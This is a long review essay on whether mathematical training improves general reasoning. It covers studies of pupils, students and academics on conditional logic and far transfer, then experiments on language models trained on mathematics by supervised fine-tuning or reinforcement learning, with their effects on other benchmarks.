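| Modus ponens | There is a T | There is a 7 | Yes | about 100% | +0.41 |
| Denial of the antecedent | There is no T | There is no 7 | No | 55% | −0.61 |
| Affirmation of the consequent | There is a 7 | There is a T | No | 75% | −0.47 |
| Modus tollens | There is no 7 | There is no T | Yes | 60% | −0.45 |

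The two invalid conclusions don't follow because the rule allows a card with another letter to have a 7 too. Modus tollens is valid because any card with a T must have a 7, so a card without a 7 can't have a T. After a year of mathematics, the pupils were better at three of the four inferences and worse at modus tollens. The literature pupils did not change significantly on any of the four.

This pattern suggests that the mathematics pupils had changed their understanding of "if". Someone who thinks that T and 7 always go together will accept all four conclusions. Someone who thinks that the rule doesn't apply to cards without a T will accept only modus ponens. Psychologists call this reading "defective" because it leaves the rule neither true nor false when there is no T. Logicians use a third reading, in which only a T without a 7 breaks the rule. This reading supports both modus ponens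 and modus tollens.

Attridge and Inglis scored every pupil's answers against each reading. The mathematics group moved towards the defective reading by 0.88 standard deviations and towards the logician's reading by 0.49. The scoring allows a group to move towards the logician's reading while getting worse at modus tollens, as this one did. A pupil who accepts everything agrees with the logician on 16 of the 32 questions. If the same pupil later accepts only modus ponens, the score rises to 24, because the pupil correctly rejects 16 invalid conclusions and wrongly rejects 8 valid ones. Whether this counts as learning to reason better depends on the weight given to modus tollens. On the whole it looks like an improvement, though not the one that defenders of formal discipline have promised.

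The course had not taught any of this directly. Attridge and Inglis checked 929 questions from three years of first-year A-level papers and found only one explicit "if…then" sentence. They suggest that pupils pick up the habit from ordinary algebra, which runs forwards from an assumption. For example, if *x*² + 8*x* + 19 = 0, then (*x* + 4)² + 3 = 0, which is impossible because a square is never negative, so the equation has no real solution. The reasoning doesn't work backwards, because other equations, such as *x*² + 1 = 0, also have no real solution. Pupils who do hundreds of these exercises get plenty of practice at modus ponens, but they seldom need modus tollens until they meet proof by contradiction, which students are known to find very hard.

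### Ability, thinking style and who stays

Before the course began, the mathematics pupils scored higher than the literature pupils on a set of Raven's matrices, averaging 9.6 out of 18 compared with 6.9. They also scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, with 1.8 out of 3 compared with 0.9. Psychologists use this test to measure thinking style, meaning how willing people are to check their first idea. Each of its three short questions has a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

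These differences don't account for the result. On the questions about cards, the two groups started level and moved apart during the year. Both improved slightly on the matrices and the reflection test, by amounts that did not differ significantly. Attridge and Inglis found that the only significant predictor of how far a pupil moved towards the defective reading was the subject the pupil was taking. So a year of mathematics apparently changed how pupils dealt with "if" without making them more intelligent or more reflective. Defenders of formal discipline can point to this change, but the theory predicts a gain in general ability, and the study found no sign of one.

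With about 80 pupils, the study could easily have missed a small effect. It also lost 33 of its 77 mathematics pupils, mostly because they had moved schools or changed courses. Their starting scores were similar to those of the pupils who stayed. But the pupils who gave up mathematics may be those it was affecting least, and starting scores wouldn't show that. Attridge and Inglis also point out that all the mathematics pupils had chosen the subject, so mathematics might not change pupils who were made to study it.

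Other studies fit the finding fairly well. Lehman and Nisbett (1990) followed American undergraduates over four years. Among the natural scientists, those who took more mathematics courses improved more at conditional reasoning, though the test had only four questions. In *Conditional inference and advanced mathematical study*, Inglis and Simpson found that new mathematics undergraduates already reasoned differently about "if" statements from other students of similar intelligence, and that their reasoning did not change during their first year. If the A-level result is right, most of the change had happened before they arrived at university.

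*Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* (Cresswell and Speelman, 2020) summarises later work by Inglis and his colleagues, which covered pupils in England and Cyprus and followed some people for up to two years. Mathematics students again became more likely to reject the two invalid conclusions, and a second study confirmed that the English students became less likely to accept modus tollens.

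Teaching logic itself has worked less well. Attridge and Inglis describe a 1986 experiment in which 40 hours of training in these four inferences produced no significant improvement. Nisbett, who worked on the experiment, adds that even two years of graduate study in philosophy did not improve conditional reasoning. He thinks people find the less intuitive rules of logic too artificial to absorb.

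The 1986 experiment used a different test, though, the Wason selection task. Four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides include a D, a 3 and a 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about 10% of people get this right, and the most common mistake is to choose the D and the 3. Someone with the defective reading would probably turn over only the D, and would be marked wrong. Learning mathematics could therefore change how people understand "if" without raising their scores on this task.

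Even within mathematics, the content of a problem seems to affect how people apply logical rules. Braithwaite and Rafferty (2025), in *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content*, argue that people's conclusions depend on the examples they can think of. Every multiple of 4 is even, for instance, and a pupil who thinks of 6 will see at once that not every even number is a multiple of 4. If this is how people reason, mathematics students may seem better at logic partly because they know more examples.

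### From first-year students to professors

Cresswell and Speelman tested a much wider range of reasoning. They gave 11 questions to five groups at an Australian university, 197 people in all. The introductory group were first-years with weak school mathematics who had to take one mathematics unit for a degree in another subject, such as biology. The standard group had fair to good school results. The two advanced groups were first- and second-year students with a strong interest in mathematics. The last group were research academics in the mathematical sciences. The table shows, for some of the questions, the percentage who answered correctly.

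| Question | Introductory | Standard | Advanced, first year | Advanced, second year | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection task | 5% | 4% | 12% | 39% | 37% |
| Two drivers | 16% | 19% | 56% | 64% | 73% |
| Jack, Anne and George | 19% | 19% | 29% | 48% | 53% |
| Bat and ball | 60% | 89% | 100% | 93% | 90% |
| Two hospitals | 32% | 48% | 44% | 52% | 47% |

Several of these questions are really mathematics problems. In the drivers question, one driver covers 100 miles at 50 miles an hour, and the other drives the first 50 miles at 45 miles an hour and the rest at 55. Most people expect a tie, but the second driver finishes about 73 seconds later because he spends more time at the slower speed. People who have studied more mathematics ought to do better on this question, but that would be weak evidence about their reasoning elsewhere.

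The question about Jack is more informative because it involves no calculation. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Most people say there is no way of knowing, since they aren't told whether Anne is married. The academics and the second-years again did much better than the introductory group.

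On the selection task, turning over only the D accounted for 20% of the wrong answers in the introductory group and 53% among the academics. This difference is what the defective reading predicts, and it suggests that the habit Attridge and Inglis saw in A-level pupils can last throughout a career in mathematics.

Cresswell and Speelman's cross-sectional study compares different people at one time instead of following the same people over time, so it can't separate the effects of training from those of selection. Suppose 40 of 100 new students can solve the question about Jack, and no course changes this. If 30 of those 40 go on to advanced mathematics, but only 20 of the other 60 do, then 60% of the advanced students will be able to solve it, compared with 40% of the new students, even though the courses didn't improve anyone's ability to solve it.

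Some of the gap very probably comes from selection. In the introductory group, 26% solved all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, compared with 70–77% of the other groups. Attridge and Inglis found a large difference on the same test among 16-year-olds who had just begun their A-levels, and this difference did not grow significantly over the year.

The overall scores also stopped rising early. The academics did not do significantly better than first-year advanced students, despite having doctorates and, in many cases, long experience. One explanation is that mathematics improves this sort of reasoning only up to a point, which students reach at school or soon afterwards. But the same plateau would appear if universities had selected good reasoners and taught them mathematics without improving their reasoning. Cresswell and Speelman accept that their data fit both explanations.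 They add that some people got everything right, so the questions may have been too easy to separate the best groups.

The researchers also couldn't tell which participants had already seen the questions. All the questions are well known, and a professor is more likely than a first-year biology student to have seen the bat-and-ball question before. The same problem in tests of AI models is called contamination. Recruitment also differed between the student groups. The first-years volunteered during optional help sessions and the second-years during a weekly class with their lecturer.

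### Rules that people do carry over

The academics did no better than the students on the question about hospitals. About 45 babies are born each day in a large hospital and 15 in a small one. Which hospital has more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies are boys? The small one does, because small samples vary more. If boys and girls are equally likely, it will have about 55 such days and the large one about 25. Fewer than half of the mathematicians got this right, and half gave the usual wrong answer, that both hospitals would have about the same number of such days.

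People can learn the law of large numbers quite quickly. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught it in brief laboratory sessions and found that people then used statistical reasoning more often and better. In one of Nisbett's examples, David is choosing between two colleges. His friends at the first like it and his friends at the second are unenthusiastic, but on a one-day visit he has a better time at the second. Most people without statistical training tell him to follow his own impressions. Training helps people see that one day is a tiny sample and that his friends have a much larger one.

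According to Nisbett, training in statistics works with abstract examples, such as coloured balls in an urn, and with everyday ones, but it works best with both together. The effects lasted at least several weeks. He thinks statistics is easier to teach than logic because people already have a rough idea of it, which lessons can refine.

What people study seems to affect their reasoning more than how hard or abstract the subject is. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, compared graduate students in psychology, medicine, chemistry and law. One test problem in this line of research describes a slimming club that 138 people joined. The 81 who stayed for three months lost an average of 9.7 pounds, but the people who left may have been those who were losing nothing. By Nisbett's account, two years of psychology, a field in which researchers often have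 to consider who dropped out of a study, made students much better at noticing such flaws. Medicine helped somewhat, but law and chemistry did not help, even though chemists use a good deal of mathematics.

These findings support a modest version of formal discipline. Some mathematical ideas are useful for thinking about ordinary life, and people who learn them sometimes use them there. But the benefit comes from the particular idea, so a course that doesn't cover sampling is unlikely to help with the hospital problem.

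People may also know the mathematics but not think to use it, like the students who had read about the fortress and didn't connect it with the tumour. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025), a study of training in deduction, cites experiments in which people did better at the bat-and-ball problem right after solving a similar equation. The equation probably reminded them of a method they already knew.

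### Brain training and years at school

Two large bodies of research on whether practice can improve general ability seem to contradict each other. The first concerns cognitive training, in which people practise demanding tasks in the hope of becoming more intelligent. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 14 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many experiments. These covered 21,968 participants who had trained their working memory, learned music or chess, or played video games, some of which involved physical exercise.

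People got better at tasks similar to those they had practised. On more distant tasks, the average gain was 0.12 standard deviations before any corrections. It fell to zero when Gobet and Sala counted only studies whose control groups also did something demanding, and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Without a demanding alternative, people in the control group may not expect to improve, and the effect of their lower expectations can be mistaken for an effect of the training.

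Many researchers disagree. In 2019, 48 of them argued that every programme is different and that grouping them together hides the ones that work. Gobet and Sala tested this and found that the results of different kinds of training varied no more than expected by chance. They also reject the idea that training helps some people and not others. If the true average effect is zero and some people gain, others must lose, and it is hard to see why memory exercises would make anyone less intelligent.

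The other body of research concerns schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated how many IQ points an extra year of education adds. (Fifteen points are one standard deviation.) They included only studies that used one of three methods to separate the effect of school from the tendency of clever children to stay there longer:

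| Method | Points per year |
|---|---|
| Compare people who had similar test scores when young but then spent different lengths of time in education | 1.2 |
| Compare people before and after a government raised the school-leaving age | 2.1 |
| Compare children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 |

*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015) describes a Norwegian reform that is a good example of the second method. The government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, but different areas made the change at different times. Men took an intelligence test when they entered military service at 19. Comparing over 100,000 of them suggested a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling.

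The smallest of the three estimates is also the least secure. Test scores contain some luck, so people with equal scores at 12 may not have had equal ability, and the abler ones probably stayed in education longer. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) concludes that the estimated benefit of higher education shrinks when researchers account for this measurement error. The estimates based on reforms and cutoff dates are better evidence because children don't choose when they are born or when the law changes.

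The results on training and schooling can both be right, partly because they come from different comparisons. Gobet and Sala compared memory training with some other demanding activity. The studies of schooling compared school with whatever young people would otherwise be doing. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) notes that this might be a job or unemployment, either of which may make fewer demands on memory and reasoning. Thorndike compared school subjects with one another, so he could find almost no benefit from algebra in particular even if a year at school, with or without algebra, made pupils more intelligent.

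School is also much longer and broader than a training programme. Pupils spend years learning words, facts and methods, many of which help on an intelligence test. In the studies of cutoff dates, an extra year of school added 6.2 points on tests of what schools teach, such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 points on other tests. Many separate, narrow gains could raise the total score without any change in a general capacity. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't tell whether this had happened, because most of the studies they collected used individual tests and didn't measure the general factor.

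The gain from schooling on untaught tests is evidence against the view that far transfer never occurs. Gobet and Sala call the absence of far transfer an invariant of human cognition, a broader claim than their evidence on games, music and memory exercises supports. But the schooling results don't establish the theory of formal discipline, because nobody has worked out how much of the benefit, if any, comes from mathematics.

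### How far the learning travelled

Barnett and Ceci proposed a more detailed scheme than "near" and "far" in 2002, and Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, draw on it to treat transfer as a continuum. The distance of transfer depends on what people have to carry over and how much the context changes, including the subject, place, purpose, and time elapsed. For the Indian children who calculated perfectly when selling vegetables but failed at written sums, the subject changed only a little, but the place and purpose changed a lot.

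| What people learned | What the test involved | When and where |
|---|---|---|
| A-level mathematics | Abstract rules about letters and numbers | End of the same school year, on paper at school |
| The law of large numbers | Everyday choices | Up to several weeks later |
| Ignoring money already spent | Opinions on various decisions | Two weeks later, by telephone |
| Reading about science and society | School mathematics | Up to 14 months after the lessons ended |
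| Anything taught in an extra year of school | Intelligence tests | In some studies, more than 50 years later |

By this measure, the effect of A-level mathematics did not extend very far beyond the subject. The pupils had never studied rules about cards, but they were still working with letters and numbers in a school exam. Attridge and Inglis did not test whether the pupils had become better at judging a newspaper article.

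The telephone study is one of the most demanding tests of transfer here. In under an hour, Nisbett and his colleagues taught students that money they have already spent shouldn't affect what they do next. For example, someone with tickets to a basketball game who learns that the star player is out and it has begun to snow should go only if they would still go had the tickets been free. Two weeks later the researchers phoned the students, pretending to conduct an opinion poll, and asked questions that looked quite different from those in the lesson. Students who had taken the lesson applied the rule more often than others did. The subject, place and purpose had all changed, but the students had only one simple rule to apply.

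Gilbert and Kim provide rare evidence from a randomised experiment in thirty American schools. Some schools were assigned a programme of reading about science and social studies, starting in first grade, while the others kept their ordinary lessons. During the pandemic, all the schools received the third-grade part of the programme. In fourth grade, children from the schools assigned the full programme scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in mathematics. Better reading seemed to account for about half of this difference, but that estimate is less certain than the total because it relies on a statistical model.

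This is transfer into mathematics rather than out of it, and it makes sense because the state mathematics test consisted mostly of word problems. It also means that a child's score on word problems can rise without extra mathematics teaching, so even a real improvement in the score may not be an improvement in mathematical ability.

### Advanced study and elementary problems

Very little of this research concerns elementary mathematics. The A-level pupils were learning calculus and trigonometry, and Cresswell and Speelman's participants were all at university. If advanced mathematics does change how people reason about conditional statements, the likely cause is long practice at deriving one statement from another. Elementary problems involve much less of this. The most direct evidence about elementary work is still Thorndike's century-old finding on arithmetic, which gives the theory almost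 no support.

Better evidence would be hard to get. Attridge and Inglis could find pupils who had given up mathematics at 16, but nearly every child learns arithmetic, so there is no natural comparison group for it. No school would withhold arithmetic from half a class for an experiment. Researchers can, however, easily train one copy of a language model on mathematics and leave another alone.

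## What happens when a model is trained only on mathematics

If researchers train only one of two identical copies of a language model on mathematics and then test both on other subjects, any difference too large to be chance must come from that training. Correlations between released models can't establish the effect of mathematics training, because those models may also differ in size and in the text they learned from.

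Training on mathematics changes how models perform on other tasks, sometimes by a lot. Whether they get better or worse depends on the training method, the starting model and the test. Training on logic or games can help just as much.

### Two ways to train on the same problems

Most of these experiments start from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Researchers then train it further in one of two ways.

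Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on problems with finished solutions, often written by a stronger model. Training adjusts the parameters so that each token of the solution becomes more probable. The model learns to imitate everything about the solutions, including their length, layout and phrasing.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions, and a program checks only the final answers. A common version, called GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below. Training makes the 4 correct attempts more probable and the other 12 less probable. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that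 problem.

Huan and colleagues first compared more than 20 models that other teams had already trained to reason. They report how well the gains transferred for nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and six trained with reinforcement learning (RL). On tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation, each of the nine SFT models did worse on average than the model it started from, while five of the six RL models did better.

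This comparison has a serious flaw. Seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that already followed instructions well, so they had a lot of existing ability to lose, whereas all six RL models started from base models. Several of the 15 had also trained on subjects other than mathematics, so their results don't show the effect of mathematics alone.

The team therefore ran a controlled experiment, training Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and the team kept those with correct answers. One set of solutions included long deliberation and another did not. For RL, Qwen3-14B-Base tried the same problems itself. The table shows the scores as percentages.

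| Test | Base model | SFT, with deliberation | SFT, without deliberation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
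| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| Conversation about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| Timing of everyday events (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model improved on all eight tests outside mathematics. Both SFT models got worse at programming and healthcare exams and on all four tests that need little reasoning.

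One example shows how SFT can do this. The researchers asked for a resignation email and told each model to repeat the request before writing anything else. The RL model did so and then wrote the email. The SFT model began "Okay, so I need to write an email", which broke the instruction, and then deliberated repetitively for more than 3,000 tokens. It had learned from mathematics solutions to think aloud at length, and it did so here even though the request didn't call for it.

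The two methods used the same problems but differed in more than their use of imitation or reward. SFT's learning rate was 50 times as high, which means larger adjustments at each step, and these might have caused some of the damage.

Huan and colleagues argue that RL causes less forgetting because it changes the model less. They compared the word choices in each model's email with what the base model would have written, and found 14 notable differences for the RL model and 158 for the SFT model. Their measurements of internal activity support the argument less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift was 36.9 for the RL model and 38.2 for the SFT model with deliberation. Despite these similar shifts, the RL model improved on all four tests while the SFT model got worse on all four.

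*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun et al., 2025) divides reasoning into five skills: calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. Training on mathematics with reinforcement learning kept the five skills fairly even, while supervised fine-tuning often strengthened one or two and pushed others below the base model's level. Neither method helped much outside reasoning tasks.

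### How one planning test dominates the index

To summarise transfer in one number, Huan and colleagues use a transferability index. For each test, they divide the change in score by the old score. They average these relative gains within each group of tests, and then calculate:

index = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere) ÷ (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 0 means no transfer on average, and 100 means the model's relative gain was as large outside mathematics as in it.

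The RL model's relative gains on the four mathematics tests are 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 176%. Its gains on the four other reasoning tests (science, programming, planning and healthcare) are 35%, 37%, 511% and 7%, an average of 148%. The index is therefore about 84.

The 511% figure comes from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. This test accounts for 87% of the total gain in its group, mainly because the base model scored so low on it. The same rise from a starting score of 50% would have counted as only 109%. Without the planning test, the index falls to 15.

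| Model | Average relative gain in mathematics | Index for other reasoning, as printed | Index recomputed from the scores | Without the planning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 176% | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
| SFT, with deliberation | 157% | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| SFT, without deliberation | 18% | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |

The index is a poor measure of whether skill in mathematics carries over to other tasks, because it divides by the gain in mathematics. All three models gained about the same amount on the planning test, but the one that improved least in mathematics has by far the highest index, 741.5.

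Two of the printed indices don't match the scores, even in the latest version of the paper, from October 2025. The corrected figures put SFT with deliberation slightly ahead of RL, reversing the printed order. The printed 68.6 equals that model's planning score, so it may be a copying error. The paper also gives the RL model's average on the four other reasoning tests as 60.0, but the listed scores average 51.0.

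The index for tasks that need little reasoning has the same weakness. The RL model's value is 29.3, but 88% of the gain comes from the conversation test, on which the base model scored 10.0%. Without that test, the index is less than 5. In the audit of existing models, the highest value in this category, 104.5, was for a small model whose scores rose from 0.3% to 1.3% on conversation and from 1.1% to 2.1% on spotting false statements. Its scores on the other two tests fell slightly.

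The scores themselves are better evidence than the index. They show that SFT harmed performance on a broad range of non-reasoning tasks. They also show that the RL model's gains were real but mostly modest, except for a large gain in science and two very large gains on tests the base model could hardly do.

### The same problems with another model

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used essentially the same problems to train the same Qwen base model and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that already followed instructions. They tested both models on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and on 8 of them RL moved the two models' scores in opposite directions. The table shows some of the scores before and after RL.

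| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
| Planning | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| Programming contests | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
| Timing of everyday events | 50.0% → 63.5% | 76.5% → 68.1% |
| Using software tools | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
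| Conversation about a passage | 11.8% → 53.6% | 52.3% → 78.6% |
| Following instructions | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

Qwen improved on 8 of the 14 tests and Gemma on 4. Some of the changes are small enough to be chance, but the differences in planning, tool use and everyday timing are larger. Gemma also gained much less in mathematics, so it had less to transfer. Still, someone who knew only that a model had trained on these problems could not have predicted whether it would get better or worse at planning.

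The results for Qwen alone are hard to reconcile with the earlier study. Huan and colleagues found that RL made it slightly better at following instructions and better at spotting false statements, whereas Cheng and colleagues found losses of nearly 7 points on both. The two teams used the same starting model and type of training, but they trained for different numbers of steps (140 and 200) and ran the tests differently. A change in either can apparently turn a small gain into a loss.

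SFT produced a sharper contrast between mathematics and everything else than RL did. The SFT version of Qwen became the best at mathematics of all the models in the experiment. It scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, almost twice the RL version's score, but did worse than its base model on 10 of the 14 other tests. Gemma got worse on all 14 after SFT.

### Strategies that the model already has

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by distinguishing between choosing a strategy and carrying it out. On their account, RL mostly changes how often a model chooses each strategy it already has. Training on mathematics makes the model favour strategies that work on mathematics, and this preference spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way.

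The theory can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose that, on some new problem, a base model would choose among four strategies:

| Strategy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate step by step | 40% | 57% |
| List every case | 30% | 43% |
| Recall a fact | 20% | 0% |
| Answer in one word | 10% | 0% |

Mathematics training favours the first two. In the limit that the theory describes, the other strategies disappear, and the favoured ones keep their old proportions. The new figures are 40 ÷ 70 and 30 ÷ 70. In general, the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes:

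(original probability of strategies that are both favoured and suitable) ÷ (original probability of all favoured strategies)

If only step-by-step calculation works on the new problem, the model's chance of choosing a suitable method rises from 40% to 57%, which is transfer. If either calculation or recall works, the chance falls slightly, from 60% to 57%. If only a one-word answer works, it falls from 10% to 0%, which is forgetting. The same training causes all three changes. A model with different starting habits would get different figures, as Qwen and Gemma did.

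In the theory, RL keeps every strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT discards more because it keeps only those that appear in the example solutions. This would explain why Gemma lost more than Qwen after SFT, since a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions and its strategies were probably closer to the smaller Qwen's than to Gemma's.

Cheng and colleagues looked for these changes in Qwen's solutions to 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each before and after RL. They used another language model to group the attempts by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. However, 12.7% of the attempts after RL used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. The model may have learned these strategies during RL, or the base model may already have used them, but too rarely to appear in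 16 attempts. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, the probability that it won't appear in 16 attempts is 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or 44%.

The team also gave each model 1,024 attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If RL only makes a model use its existing good strategies more often, it should raise the success rate on a single attempt more than the share of problems the model solves at least once. On AIME 2024, Qwen's single-attempt score rose from 16% to 33%, while the share of problems it solved at least once fell from 90% to 83%, a difference of only 2 problems out of 30. On BoxNet, a planning task about moving boxes, the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%.

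The theory makes sense of gains and losses that would otherwise look random, but it can't yet predict them. To do that, researchers would need to know which strategies a new task requires and how similarly the model treats that task and the training problems. The theory also assumes that the set of strategies is fixed from the start, so it can't show that RL never creates new ones. Finally, it assumes that training doesn't improve how well the model executes a strategy on a new task, although in practice it might.

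### When the GSM8K score rises

Most of these experiments use competition problems. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also reports GSM8K scores, so it is the most relevant to elementary mathematics. Zhou, Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of mathematical training, using some models they trained themselves and others that were already public. The last column counts the tests of reasoning outside mathematics on which the model scored higher than it had before the training.

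| Starting model | Training | GSM8K | Other tests improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Short worked solutions | 40.7% → 72.4% | 2 of 8 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematical web text | 40.7% → 64.8% | 4 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Mathematical text | 48.8% → 66.7% | 6 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 62.9% → 91.9% | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 82.9% → 96.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 long solutions | 95.9% → 94.5% | 6 of 6 |

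The model with the largest gain on GSM8K, 32 points, improved on the smallest share of other tests. Its training solutions came mainly from GSM8K and a set of competition problems, so it had practised exactly what GSM8K measures. It showed almost no improvement elsewhere, though most of its losses were only one to three points.

The last row shows the reverse. A public model called LIMO was trained on only 817 mathematics problems, with long solutions in which the writer checks and corrects the work. Its GSM8K score fell slightly, partly because it had little room to rise, but its score on logic-grid puzzles rose from 26.4% to 44.5%, and it improved on every other reasoning test. Someone looking only at GSM8K would have concluded that the training had failed.

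The length of the solutions seems to matter a lot. Zhou and colleagues took the 1,000 examples used to train another public model, s1.1, most of them mathematical, and had a language model shorten the solutions. Training on the long versions improved results on five of the six other reasoning tests, while training on the short versions worsened results on five of the six. Both versions used the same questions, so the models transferred a way of working through problems. Models trained on long solutions also wrote much more in other subjects. LIMO's answers to a set of logic questions grew from about 400 tokens to 2,300.

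This result complicates the view that SFT memorises while RL generalises, which *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the prevailing narrative. LIMO is an SFT model, and its reasoning improved well outside mathematics. Huan and colleagues also tested LIMO, and their scores fit both findings. It gained in science, programming and planning, where long deliberation helps, but lost a few points on all four tests that need little reasoning, where deliberating gets in the way of a short reply.

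### Whether it has to be mathematics

All these studies compare a trained model with an untrained one, so they can't show that the mathematics caused the gains. Perhaps any demanding practice would have produced the same gains. Studies of people have the same problem, and the best ones give the control group some other demanding activity.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *When Domains Interact*. They used RL to train four copies of a small Qwen model, each on 5,000 problems from one subject: mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. In the logic problems, some people on an island always tell the truth and the others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. The table shows the gain on each test in percentage points.

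| Training subject | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training made the model much better at mathematics. Training on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars helped nearly as much as training on mathematics. The four copies of the model scored between 36% and 42% on the mathematics test at the start, even though they were practically identical, so a difference of a point or two is not meaningful.

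Mathematics training transferred to science, but less than logic or puzzle training of the same length. It raised science scores by 9 points over an untrained model, compared with 13 for logic and 19 for puzzles.

Improving at logic or puzzles mostly required training on that same kind of problem. The logic score reached 98% after training on logic but no more than 33% after anything else. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model's training text already contained a great deal of mathematics but rather little logic of this kind. If so, almost any further training can bring out the mathematics the model has already learned. A higher mathematics score would then be a sensitive sign that some training has happened, but would reveal little about what the model has learned.

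The order of training matters too. In a separate evaluation, a copy trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but only 25.4% after further training on mathematics. Training on mathematics first and science second gave 40.8%. So training on mathematics can help prepare a model for science if it comes first, but can erase some of the science the model has learned if it comes second.

Other experiments also find that mathematics is not uniquely useful for training general reasoning. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 simple games drawn with text characters. The model then scored 63% on a varied set of generated reasoning problems, higher than copies trained on either mathematics or programming. The comparison used one model and one set of problems, so the result could differ with others.

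Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tested transfer into mathematics on much harder problems. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model four kinds of grid puzzle and no mathematics at all. It first imitated puzzle solutions by a stronger model, and then practised with RL. They gave it 32 attempts at each of 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems and counted how many it solved at least once:

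- **Before the puzzles:** 16%
- **After imitating puzzle solutions:** 23%
- **After ordinary RL on puzzles:** 29%
- **After RL with a bonus for unusual correct solutions (instead of ordinary RL):** 36%

The model already knew a lot of mathematics, and training on the puzzles seems to have taught it to use what it knew. Before training, its solutions to the mathematics problems contained about 3 recognisable steps, such as calculating or checking. After the model was trained to imitate the puzzle solutions, they contained about 20. Ordinary RL then lengthened the runs of calculating and checking, but made the model put forward a tentative idea 70% less often and abandon a failing approach 80% less often. The bonus brought back some of these habits.

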